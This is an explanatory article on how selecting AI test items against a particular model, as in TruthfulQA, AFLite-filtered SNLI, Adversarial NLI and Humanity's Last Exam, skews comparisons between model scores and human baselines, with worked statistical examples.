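# What human baselines mean when AI safety test items are adversarially selected

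## The claim "below human level" and the tests behind it

Researchers often compare an AI model's score with people's scores on the same questions, and conclude that the model is below, at or above human level. The comparison helps readers who have no other way to judge whether 58% is a good result. But the makers of many of these tests tried candidate questions on a model first and kept the ones it got wrong, since questions that a model already answers correctly reveal little about its weaknesses. Researchers then have to work out how much of the gap between the two scores comes from the model and how much from this selection. Much of the theory relevant to this measurement problem comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare groups of candidates on imperfect sets of questions.

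### TruthfulQA and its human score

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often language models repeat falsehoods that many people believe. A language model learns to predict text, much of it from the web, so a superstition that people repeat often enough becomes a likely answer. The researchers called such an answer an "imitative falsehood". They expected larger models to produce more of them, because larger models learn their training text better, and that is roughly what they found. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) gave a true but useless reply about glass reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

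Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions themselves, in two rounds. In the first, they wrote questions that they thought some people would answer falsely, put each one several times to GPT-3-175B, the largest version of GPT-3, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used their sense of what the model got wrong to write 380 "unfiltered" questions, which they didn't test on it. The final test has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and finance. They did not publish how many questions they dropped in the first round.

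An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was scored as fully truthful. The authors graded the answers themselves, without seeing which model or prompt had produced each one. The best model result came from GPT-3-175B with a "helpful" prompt, a short text before the question that told the model to avoid common myths and to decline to answer unless it was completely certain. With this prompt, the model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for the human. The model's answers were both true and informative on 21% of the questions, and the human's on 87%.

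The human figure came from one person, so it cannot show how much people differ. Lin and colleagues had recruited this participant to find out how often an outsider would disagree with their answer key, and then used the same answers as the human reference. The participant answered 250 questions drawn at random from the full set, with internet access, which GPT-3 did not have. The suggested time was two minutes per question, but the participant spent less. The graders marked 6% of the answers false, and suspected that about a third of those reflected disagreement with the key and the rest were slips.

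### What the filter did to the scores

Lin and colleagues published each model's average truth score, a graded mark between 0 and 1, for the whole test and for the unfiltered questions alone. Readers can calculate the average for the filtered questions from these two averages and the number of questions in each part.

| Model | Filtered (437) | Unfiltered (380) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-175B, default prompt (used for filtering) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
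| GPT-3-175B, "helpful" prompt | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3-6.7B | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3-350M | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2-1.5B | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedQA-2.8B | 0.40 | 0.38 |

With around 400 questions in each part, a difference of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. The model that did the filtering scored half as well on the filtered questions as on the others, which is the largest drop in the table and far outside that margin. The smallest GPT-3 also scored lower on the filtered questions. The scores of GPT-2 and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with a different design and training data, dropped little or not at all.

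The second row uses the same network as the first with different text before the question, yet surprisingly, the filter barely changed its score. The filter therefore worked against GPT-3-175B *with its default prompt*, while the well-known 58% comes from the set-up in the second row. These numbers don't support the suspicion that filtering produced the gap between 58% and 94%. Even on unfiltered questions, the filtering model scored only 0.28, far below the participant's score, which covers a random mix of filtered and unfiltered questions.

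The unfiltered questions are not a neutral sample either. Their writers produced them right after hundreds of trials against GPT-3-175B and targeted things they expected models to get wrong. The table therefore isolates the effect of the mechanical filtering step. It cannot show how the models would have done on questions from someone who had never seen GPT-3 fail, and TruthfulQA has no such questions about misconceptions.

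Three years later, the filter limited what another study could test. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much scores had risen merely because TruthfulQA was public and had leaked into training data. They wrote new questions that neither statistical tests nor human judges could tell apart from the originals, and compared each model's scores on the two sets. Later GPT-3 models (Babbage-002 and Davinci-002) did significantly better on the unfiltered part of TruthfulQA than on the filtered part. To write convincing new *filtered* questions, the researchers would have needed the version of GPT-3 used for the original filtering, which was no longer available. They therefore used only unfiltered questions about common misconceptions. Across twenty models, they found scores inflated by as much as 16 percentage points, with GPT-4's inflated by 11.

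Anyone who selects test questions against a commercial model faces the same difficulty. The model's owner may withdraw it, and then nobody can select a second set of questions in the same way.

### Scores since 2021

More recent TruthfulQA figures are plentiful but hard to compare. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, report that contemporary models approach the human baseline on a two-option version that TruthfulQA's creators released in 2025. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) puts DeepSeek-v3, Doubao-1.5-pro and Gemini-2.0-flash at about 67% each, using its own scoring system. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), which kept the original written-answer format but used another model as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was truthful on 70% of questions. None of these four models was among the strongest by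 late 2026.

The multiple-choice figures have a worse problem than disagreement, which is that a simple classifier can often pick the true answer without seeing the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The two-option version was a response to this result. On that version, Namjoo and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on six features of the answers' wording, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without access to any question, where guessing gives 50%. The best model on one public leaderboard scored 66.9% in May 2026, though on a different task, since the models there did get the questions. Part of the explanation for the classifier's score is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation,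 against 6% of the false ones, according to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds that TruthfulQA has become saturated because it is in models' training data, and that some of its official answers are wrong. It would not be safe to compare any of these newer scores with the 94% from 2021, because the participant then wrote answers without seeing any options and had presumably never met the questions before.

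### The terms

An *item* is one question, prompt or scenario in a test, scored on its own. The *item pool* is every candidate item, including those the makers later discarded, so TruthfulQA's pool is its 817 items plus the unknown number discarded because GPT-3-175B consistently got them right. *Adversarial selection* means keeping or writing items because a particular model fails them. Both of Lin and colleagues' rounds fit this definition, the second more loosely, and later test makers have automated the procedure. The *adversary model* is the model whose failures decide which items stay. For TruthfulQA it is GPT-3-175B, and the table above is a reason to name its prompt as well.

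A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same items given to models, used as a reference for the models' scores. The group can be as small as one person. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests whether models' stated confidence matches how often they are right, had a single human tester, who answered 200 items. The tester got 70.5% right, fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 (76.0%) or GPT-5 at its standard setting (76.6%), but had a smaller calibration error than every model. Those two models were therefore above human level in accuracy and below it in calibration, on the same items and compared with the same person.

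### Ability, conduct and resistance to attack

Tests also differ in what they measure. A test of ability measures the best a model can do. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 multiplied 1241 by 123 and answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A *conduct test* measures how a model behaves, such as whether it deceives, flatters or breaks a rule, and a model can fail one even when it is able to behave otherwise. A test of resistance to attack measures how well a system holds up while someone tries to make it fail, so the score also depends on the attacker's skill and persistence.

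TruthfulQA is mostly a test of conduct, although people often cite it as a test of knowledge. Switching from the default prompt to the "helpful" one raised GPT-3-175B from 20% truthful answers to 58%, but the share of answers both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Most of the gain in truthfulness came from the model declining to answer more often. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found in *WebGPT* that with the "helpful" prompt it replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. A "harmful" prompt, with sample answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, lowered truthfulness to 12.5%. That is closer to a test of resistance to attack, and the human participant faced nothing comparable.

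Adversarial selection differs from an attack, in which the attacker adapts to the system under test. The test maker instead selects items against one model beforehand, and everyone who takes the test later, human or machine, gets the same fixed list.

### Three readings of "below human level"

"Below human level" can mean that the model scored lower than humans on these items, that it has less of the ability or a weaker disposition that the items are meant to measure, or that it would do worse in use. Writers easily shift from one meaning to another, but each needs its own evidence.

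The claim that a model scored lower than a human on these items requires only that both answered the same items, or random samples of them, under the same marking rules, and that the gap exceeds the noise. TruthfulQA easily meets these conditions. The gap between the model's 58% and the human's 94% is 36 points, with an uncertainty of roughly two points from the random draw of questions. Lin and colleagues also estimated that readers would dispute their marking on 2–6% of questions. How the makers chose the items does not matter here, because the claim does not extend to other items. The claim also covers only one human participant, and extending it to people in general would require more participants.

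Lin and colleagues went further and concluded that large models of the time were "much less truthful than humans". This is a claim about the models' disposition, so it requires evidence that the failures come from that disposition rather than from quirks of the selected questions. They ran three checks. First, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, so that "What can broomsticks be used for?" became "What can mops be used for?", and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models did well on the altered versions. Second, they paraphrased the questions, and scores hardly moved. Third, they tested the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which had not been used in the filtering, and saw the same decline in truthfulness with size. These results are good evidence against the idea that odd syntax fooled the models, though Lin and colleagues admit that they are weaker evidence against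 subtler quirks of meaning.

The human participant could also look things up, while GPT-3 could not. Nakano and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and quote from what it found. The share of its answers that were truthful rose to 75%, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose to 54%. The training also used human feedback, so web access doesn't explain the whole improvement, but some of the original gap probably came from the difference in access to information. GPT-3 did tend to repeat misconceptions, but how much more than people do is much less certain. The 36-point gap was measured on this set of questions, under these conditions. High scores need the same caution. Namjoo and colleagues cite a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that reached 83% on the two-option version after training on only the answer options, without the questions.

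A claim about how truthful a model is in use needs evidence about the requests people really make, the harm that different errors do, and how readily users believe a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues warned that the TruthfulQA questions did not come from a deployed system, so results on them could overstate or understate such a system's truthfulness. WebGPT fell well short of the human baseline on TruthfulQA, which contains few questions like those Reddit users ask in a forum for simple explanations. On questions from that forum, evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to those of human demonstrators with the same browsing tool 56% of the time, counting ties as half. That does not prove WebGPT is safer to rely on. Nakano and colleagues found that evaluators struggled to spot subtle fabrications, and they worried that citations made the system's answers look more authoritative than they were.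 A preference score can therefore miss the errors that TruthfulQA was built to catch.

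## Ways of selecting items against a model, and their measured effects

TruthfulQA selected questions by hand against a single model. Other researchers had already begun selecting items against models on a much larger scale. Several of them tried more than one adversary model on the same task, so their results show more clearly how selection affects scores. Some ran an automatic filter over an existing test. Others paid people to write new items while a model tried to answer them. More recently, test makers have put experts' questions to several leading models and accepted only those that the models got wrong.

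### Filtering an existing test

The best-studied filter is AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"), which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of common sense. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues developed the theory behind it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) and applied it to other well-known tests. AFLite is meant to remove shortcuts. People paid to write thousands of test items fall into habits, and a model can score well by learning those habits instead of the task. Each item in SNLI, for example, is a pair of sentences, and the test-taker decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers train further for each task, picked the right label 72% of the time when it saw only the second sentence, compared with about 33% for guessing.

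AFLite needs a large set of items with known answers and a model to act as the adversary. It works like this:

1. Train the adversary on a small share of the items (10% for SNLI) and set those items aside. Use the trained model to turn every other item into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. Split the remaining items at random into two parts. On one part, fit a simple linear classifier that predicts the answer from the representation, and record its predictions on the other part. Repeat with many random splits.
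3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the most predictable items, up to a fixed number per pass, as long as their scores reach a threshold such as 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when too few items reach the threshold, or when the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

An item can therefore drop out even if nobody ever asked the adversary to answer it. It drops out because a very simple classifier could read the answer off the adversary's representation. Le Bras and colleagues describe the procedure as a fast approximation to an ideal filter, which would solve

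$$\min_{S \subset D,\; |S| \geq n} R(\Phi, S, M)$$

Here D is the full set of items, S is the subset to keep, n is the smallest acceptable size of S, and R is the accuracy that classifiers of type M can reach on held-out items when they see only the representation Φ. An exact solution would require searching an impractically large number of subsets. The formula includes only model accuracy, so it doesn't measure how well people do on the remaining items or keep their performance from falling.

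Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three different adversaries and reported the accuracy of RoBERTa and of people on what was left.

| Adversary | RoBERTa (%) | People (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SNLI) | 92.6 | 88.1 | +4.5 |
| ESIM with GloVe, an older design | 78.9 | 82.3 | −3.4 |
| BERT, RoBERTa's 2018 predecessor | 71.4 | 80.3 | −8.9 |
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 77.8 | −15.2 |

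RoBERTa scored above human level on the original test but 3 to 15 points below human level on the filtered versions, depending on the adversary. The human figures in all four rows come from the same annotators and the same answers.

Part of RoBERTa's fall comes from changes to its training data. Le Bras and colleagues filtered the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test items, so the RoBERTa in each filtered row was also trained on fewer and harder examples. RoBERTa trained on a random sample of SNLI as small as the most heavily filtered set still scored 88.3%, so having less training data accounts for only about 4 of the 30 points. These figures don't show how much of the rest is due to harder test items and how much to training without the shortcuts.

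People's scores fell too, by 10 points in the last row. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are simply easy along with those that contain shortcuts, and suggest that future filters should consider human performance before and after filtering.

### Writing items with a model in the loop

A filter selects from items that people wrote without seeing the adversary model's answers. When the model is in the loop, writers see its answers as they work and adapt their items.

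*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the same task as SNLI but with longer passages. A paid writer received a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a sentence to match. The writer then saw the probability the model gave to each label and, if the model was right, tried again, up to five times in the first round of the project and ten times in later rounds. Two other people checked each sentence that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. Nie and colleagues discarded sentences whose labels the checkers rejected and built the test only from confirmed model failures. This is *two-sided selection*, which means keeping items that a model fails and people get right.

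Nie and colleagues collected examples in three rounds, and after each round they trained a stronger adversary on the examples collected so far. The adversary was BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third. Only confirmed model failures qualified for the test, and they made up 18% of the sentences people wrote in the first round and 8–9% in the later rounds.

BERT scored 0% on the first-round test, by design, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 48%. On MNLI, an ordinary test of the same task, the two models were only 4 points apart (86.7% and 90.8%), so selecting items against BERT had greatly widened the gap. The order reversed when RoBERTa became the adversary. The RoBERTa model used as the adversary in the third round scored 20% on that round's test, while a BERT model trained on nearly the same examples scored 33%, which is what guessing would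 give. RoBERTa was still clearly better than BERT on MNLI and SNLI.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used the method in *Beat the AI* to build AdversarialQA, a reading test in which every answer is a phrase from a passage. The writer asked a question and highlighted the right phrase, and won if the model's answer shared too few words with that phrase. The researchers ran the exercise three times under the same rules, against BiDAF (an older and weaker model), BERT and RoBERTa. Writers beat BiDAF on 59% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44%. A question stayed in the test only if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer.

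The human score came from one randomly chosen checker per question, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives credit for partly matching answers. People scored 78.5 on the questions written against BiDAF, 76.9 on those written against BERT and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa. A new RoBERTa model, trained on ordinary questions plus all three adversarial training sets, scored 74.1, 65.1 and 52.7. This put it about 4, 12 and 21 points below people on three sets of questions that differed mainly in which model they were written against.

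Bartolo and colleagues also tested how much an adversary's score of zero depends on chance in training. They retrained each adversary ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original models had no exact matches on the test questions written against them, but the retrained copies averaged 12% for BiDAF, 19% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa. So some of the questions exploited quirks of a single training run rather than lasting weaknesses of the model. Nie and colleagues guarded against this in later rounds by training several copies of the adversary and picking one at random for each attempt.

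### Screening experts' questions

Paid writers without special training can produce reading questions, but questions at the edge of academic knowledge require experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected such questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, and offered $500,000 in prizes. The public version has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects.

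Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on four leading models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), plus o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change the question, for instance by adding answer options, so the process involved some writing against the models as well as filtering. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed and went on to two rounds of human review.

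When the exam came out in early 2025, the panel models in the published results scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). They scored above zero because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Models from outside the panel scored between 3.0% (Grok 2) and 13.4% (o3-mini, on the text-only questions). Grok 2's result suggests that the questions were hard for models of that period in general, not only for those used in the screening. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are poor evidence of progress. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested at release, so the release scores do not measure the current gap between AI and experts.

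Scores on this exam are hard to compare with human performance. The abstract refers to a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but the main results table lists only models. The evidence for the human side of the comparison is that each question's author gave a solution and reviewers approved it. The sample questions cover category theory, the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew and the tail anatomy of hummingbirds, and one person is unlikely to do well on all three.

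Experts also dispute some of the official answers. Phan and colleagues estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% in their final audit, which covered 200 questions. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions estimated the rate at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question.

Screening against models makes questions with wrong official answers more likely to survive, because a model that answers correctly appears to have failed and the question passes. About one attempt in five passed the screen, so if nearly all the questions with wrong answers got through, the screen would have raised their share about fivefold before any reviewer saw them. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later removed some errors through audits and a public scheme for reporting mistakes.

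### Eighteen adversaries and four tests

The most systematic measurement of these effects comes from *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary for AFLite and tested all 18 on every filtered set. The datasets were MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

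They also changed AFLite to filter the test items separately. The simple classifiers learned only from training items, and the models under test trained on the full, unfiltered training data. Any fall in scores therefore came from the choice of test items, whereas the cause is uncertain for the SNLI figures from Le Bras and colleagues.

On MNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45% (guessing gives about 33%). SNLI scores also fell to just above chance. Scores fell less on the two tests of common sense, where most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversaries. Phang and colleagues suspect that these tests were harder to begin with, which left fewer easy items for the simple classifiers to find.

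Filtering also changed the order of the models, and the new order depended on the adversary. The order changed most on MNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not consistently. Some of the reordering is probably noise, because a few items can move a model several places when all 18 models score between 35% and 45%. Phang and colleagues point out that rankings should become more random as more of the remaining items are too hard for all the models.

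When the adversary and the model under test came from the same pretrained model, the model under test usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose, which noise doesn't explain. Phang and colleagues had trained the two copies separately, so the penalty extended beyond the copy that did the filtering. The filtering model also had the largest drop on TruthfulQA.

The most important finding for human baselines is that stronger adversaries left items on which annotators agreed less, almost without exception. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the label that at least three of them chose became the official answer. Annotators agreed with the official answer 88.5% of the time across all the MNLI items, but only 73.2% of the time on those that survived the strongest adversary. On the items that AFLite removed in its first pass, agreement was about 91%, whichever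 model was the adversary. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled.

Agreement of this kind is often also used as the human baseline. Le Bras and colleagues report human performance on SNLI as 88.1%, the same figure that Phang and colleagues report for annotator agreement. By this measure, the best model on MNLI scored 2 points above people before filtering (90.8% against 88.5%), and every model scored at least 28 points below them after the strongest filter, although neither the models nor the annotators' answers had changed.

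This baseline also cannot fall below 60% agreement on any selection of items, because at least three of the five annotators had to support the official answer. Model accuracy can fall to chance or lower. A sufficiently severe filter will therefore put people ahead of models on such a test almost regardless of how good the models are.

The exact numbers are dated, since the largest of the 18 models had about 1.5 billion parameters and all of them needed training on thousands of examples of each task. Phang and colleagues did not include models like GPT-3, which can answer without such training. AFLite also needs a large body of labelled examples, which a test like Humanity's Last Exam does not have. For items that people had written against a model, Phang and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, while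 most other models were close to chance. However, only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for human writers, and Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them.

### The dispute over selecting on failure

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object on principle to collecting items that current models fail, which they argue is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. They want a test to cover the whole skill it is meant to measure, have a reliable answer key, contain enough items to detect real differences, and avoid rewarding models with harmful social biases.

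Selecting items that an adversary model fails is not sufficient to make a good test, because those items are a skewed sample of the task. If the adversary handles negation well, for example, items that test negation tend to be removed, even though understanding English requires it. A later model that handles negation badly would lose no points for it on such a test. Bowman and Dahl note that any imperfect model could be given a test made entirely of its own errors, and its score of zero would not show how common those errors are.

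Selecting items against a model can also reward a new model for making different errors rather than fewer, because the test leaves out the items that would expose those errors. In the third round of Adversarial NLI, for example, BERT outscored RoBERTa, a better model, only because the items had been selected against RoBERTa. A developer could exploit this effect by avoiding all the data that the adversary had learned from. Bowman and Dahl were writing about comparisons between models, but the point applies at least as strongly to people, whose errors differ from a model's for many more reasons.

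Bowman and Dahl think adversarial selection is unnecessary because test makers could get the same benefits from better design, more careful checking and more items. The main difficulty is cost. They estimate that a few thousand items are enough to tell a model that scores 80% from one that scores 81%, but that telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. An ordinary test with 500,000 items and ten labels per item would, by their estimate, cost more than $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions. By comparison, Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on all three versions of AdversarialQA, including the training data. For questions that only specialists can write, a test of the size Bowman and Dahl have in mind is hardly conceivable.

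The strongest argument for adversarial selection is that ordinary tests had stopped working, and Bowman and Dahl agree that they had. When researchers solicited tasks for SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests from 2019, they had to reject most of the submissions because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of paid annotators. By the time Bowman and Dahl wrote, models had effectively saturated the eight remaining tasks. A test can't separate good models if they all score near the maximum.

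The high scores before filtering were misleading too. RoBERTa beat people by 4.5 points on SNLI, but it could get so many items right without reading the first sentence that this lead didn't show better understanding. Filtering here replaced a comparison biased toward the model with one biased against it, and neither reliably measures the gap between the model and people. There is some evidence that the filter removed shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. Compared with training on all of SNLI, accuracy rose from 28% to 46% on one type of item and from 22% to 39% on another. On other outside tests the differences were small, and a few favored training on all of SNLI.

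Items selected against a model are also useful as training material. Adding the Adversarial NLI examples and another ordinary dataset to RoBERTa's training raised its score on the first-round test from 48% to 74% and left its SNLI score unchanged. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) later examined whether such gains carry over to ordinary material. It collected 20 rounds of examples about ten short passages in three ways: without a model, against a fixed model, and against a model retrained after every round. For the first four rounds, the examples written without a model gave the best results. By the end, models trained on examples written against the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than those trained on examples written without a model.

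Wallace and colleagues did not use adversarial selection for the test that produced this result. They and five other researchers wrote 1,000 items without a model in the loop, dropped 21 on which too few people chose the intended answer, and then collected new answers from paid annotators, who were right 93% of the time.

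## How selection alone can produce a gap

Experiments on real tests mix the effect of selection with other effects, such as wrong labels and changes in training data. A made-up example without them shows what selection alone can do.

### One pool, four tests

Suppose a person and a model answer the same pool of 1,000 items. All the official answers are right, and each test-taker would give the same answers on a second attempt.

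| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model scores 90% and the person 80%. Without changing a single answer, a test maker can draw very different tests from this pool.

| Items kept | Number | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Those the model failed | 100 | 60% | 0% |
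| Those the person failed | 200 | 0% | 80% |
| Those the model failed and the person got right | 60 | 100% | 0% |

Two-sided selection, in the last row, gives the person 100% and the model 0% however good the model is, as long as the pool has at least one item that only the person got right. Published scores are often less extreme because researchers collect new answers after choosing the items, or take the human score from different people.

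Test makers seldom keep only the items that people failed, but *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, shows what would happen if they did. All three human judgments were wrong on 43 of the puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those. A test made of only these puzzles would put people at 0%, 72.5 points below the model. The researchers looked for a common cause and found none, except that the model seemed better at producing and judging candidate answers.

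### What the kept items leave out

The human baseline on items that a model failed is a conditional probability. In the example it is

$$P(\text{person right} \mid \text{model wrong}) = \frac{P(\text{person right and model wrong})}{P(\text{model wrong})} = \frac{60}{100}$$

Who is better over the whole pool depends on a different quantity. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, which leaves

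$$P(\text{person right}) - P(\text{model right}) = P(\text{only person right}) - P(\text{only model right}) = 6\% - 16\%$$

A test maker who keeps only the model's failures throws away every item that only the model got right, so the kept items contain no information about the 16%. In a second hypothetical pool, the person and the model both get 490 items right, only the person gets 300 right, only the model gets 10 right, and neither gets the other 200. The person is much better on this pool, scoring 79% against the model's 50%. Yet on the model's 500 failures, the person scores 60% and the model 0%, the same as in the first pool.

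Publishing the model's pass rate on the pool would help, but it would not settle the matter. Even if the model gets 90% of the pool right and the person 80%, the person's score on the model's 100 failures could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of those items the person also failed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure of this overlap called error consistency, which earlier researchers had developed to compare image classifiers with people:

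$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of items that both test-takers get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance, given each one's accuracy. In the first pool, c_obs is 0.78 and c_exp is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so κ is about 0.15. If κ were zero, the person would score 80% on the items the model fails, the same as on the whole pool. The person scores only 60% on them because the two tend to fail the same items.

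Real people and models don't always overlap in this way. On the Dutch puzzles, models generally did better where more of the human judgments were right. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an opposite example from Japanese quizzes, in which 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" but GPT-4o often wrongly answered "torch". *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests how reliably models handle prompts that most people can solve, reports a reversed pattern across whole categories. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic prompts (76%, against 98% for models) and most accurate on visual ones (84%, against 83% for models). Across 19 narrower subcategories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. In a pool like that, people would probably score *higher* on the models' failures than on the pool as a whole.

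The researchers who built that exam also selected on human success, dropping any prompt that fewer than three of four raters solved. This guarantees those raters an average of at least 75% on the remaining prompts. To compare human and model errors, the researchers therefore used the raters' answers on all 315 candidate prompts, including the dropped ones.

Someone with both the test of model failures and the test of human failures could work out whether the model or the person did better on the whole pool without seeing the other items. The 40 items that the model and the person both failed appear in each test. They make up 40% of the model's failures and 20% of the person's, so the model failed half as many items as the person. Test makers rarely build the second test, but they can also estimate pool-wide scores by keeping a random share of the items they would otherwise discard and weighting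 them to represent the rest.

### Regression to the mean

So far, both test-takers have answered every item the same way each time. Real models usually answer with some randomness, and people have lapses, so some failures are bad luck. If a test maker keeps the items that a model failed and runs the same model on them again, its score will usually rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again.

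The size of the rise depends on how much the model's chance of success varies between items. Call this chance p, and suppose it follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with an average of a/(a + b). An item stays in the test only if the model fails it k times in a row, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k if the attempts are independent. Multiplying the original curve by this probability gives the curve for the items that stay:

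$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1} \times (1-p)^k = p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b+k-1}$$

Apart from a constant, this is Beta(a, b + k), so the model's expected score on a rerun is a/(a + b + k). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the model is almost sure to get most items right but has almost no chance on a minority of them.

| Failures needed to keep an item | Items left out of 1,000 | Expected score on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80% |
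| 1 | 200 | 40% |
| 2 | 120 | 27% |
| 3 | 88 | 20% |

The model is the same in every row. A rerun removes the bad luck from its score, but the kept items are still harder for it than the pool, so even a fair rerun after one failure gives half the pool average. If the model had close to an 80% chance on every item (a = 80, b = 20), nearly all its failures would be bad luck, and it would score 79% on the rerun. If it were almost certain to pass some items and almost certain to fail the rest (a = 0.008, b = 0.002), it would score below 1%. The models that Phan and colleagues used to screen Humanity's Last Exam stayed close to zero on the finished test, which suggests most of their failures were stable.

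Selection can also inflate human scores. If a test maker keeps an item because a person got it right, that person will on average do a little worse on it the next time. In two-sided selection, which keeps items that people got right and the model got wrong, new answers would therefore lower the human score and raise the model's.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a large effect of this kind in ImageNet-v2. Other researchers had built this test to be as hard as the original ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. They asked about ten people per photograph whether the label fitted, then chose new photographs whose approval rates matched those of the originals. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new version.

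Engstrom and colleagues point out that the new candidates were probably worse on average than the originals, so a candidate with a high approval rate was more likely to have been lucky. They compare this to flipping every coin in two piles ten times, where the coins in one pile always land heads and those in the other are fair. A few fair coins will also land heads ten times, and only flipping them again can distinguish them from the rigged ones. In one setting of their simplified model, with ten raters per photograph, 29% of the chosen photographs are in effect ordinary candidates that the matching did not improve.

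They then collected 40 new judgments per photograph. The new version's approval rate had been 2 points higher than the original version's in the earlier judgments, but it was about 5 points lower in the new ones, at 80.7% against 85.2%. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in model accuracy remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points. Random variation in human judgments had produced most of the apparent drop because the researchers had used those judgments to choose the photographs.

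### How the effect spreads to other models

Most models that take a test had no part in selecting its items. Selection still lowers their scores if they tend to fail the same items as the adversary. For a second model with the same accuracy m on the pool, error consistency gives its expected score on the adversary's failures:

$$P(\text{second model right} \mid \text{adversary wrong}) = m(1 - \kappa)$$

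If both models get 90% of the pool right, the second scores 90% on the kept items when κ is 0, 45% when κ is 0.5, and 0% when κ is 1. Suppose the second model is the adversary's successor and κ is 0.5. It would appear to have improved from 0% to 45% on a hard test, although the two models do equally well on the pool.

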